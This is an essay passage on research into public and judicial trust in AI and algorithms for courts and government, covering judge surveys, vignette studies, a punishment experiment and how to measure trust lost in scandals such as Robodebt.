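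*Judging AI* addresses that question more directly. It surveyed 317 judges, recruited through the National Judicial College, and found that they trusted AI more for research and education than for decisions on sentencing, bail or parole. This resembles the Lithuanian respondents' preference for using machines to gather information. Judges who read a message presenting AI as a way to enhance their role trusted it slightly more. Those with experience of AI were more willing to adopt it, but they may have tried it because they were already more willing.

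### From a story to lasting trust

Someone who reads a vignette about a defendant named John Smith has no stake in whether he goes to jail, while a real defendant has to live with the decision, hears how the judge speaks to him, and may appear before the same court again. He may also tell friends about it, which partly shapes their opinions of the court. A vignette records a first reaction to an unfamiliar idea, which could soften as people get used to the idea or harden after a widely reported mistake.

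Stated objections do not always affect what people do. In a mock-trial experiment, participants had ethical objections to machine-learning risk assessments in sentencing, but the type of assessment did not change the punishments they recommended.

People may also judge machines differently when they have something at stake. In a laboratory game played for money, players who had contributed too little to a shared project chose whether a computer or a human observer would punish them. They tended to choose the computer when the size of the penalty was uncertain and their violation was serious. They generally considered the two equally fair, but gave higher ratings to a human who chose the milder penalty. Defendants cannot choose who punishes them, and they may face jail rather than a fine of a few euros. Still, the result suggests that guilty people may value a human mainly for the chance of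 mercy, which a fixed formula does not offer.

To measure how much the Dutch benefits scandal or Robodebt damaged trust, researchers need surveys from before and after the events and a comparison with institutions that were not involved. Vignettes can't measure this damage. For example, if trust in a tax authority drops from 60% to 45% during a scandal while trust in other agencies drops from 55% to 50%, the best estimate of the scandal's effect is 10 percentage points. If the scandal also damaged trust in the other agencies, the true effect is larger.

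Even a good estimate would leave the cause uncertain, because the public might blame the algorithm, the law that turned small gaps into huge debts, or the ministers who ignored warnings. Surveys would have to ask about each separately and follow both the people who received the letters and those who only read about them. A court that introduces a predictive system in stages could survey defendants from the start in courtrooms with and without the system, survey them again a year later, and check whether they returned for their hearings.
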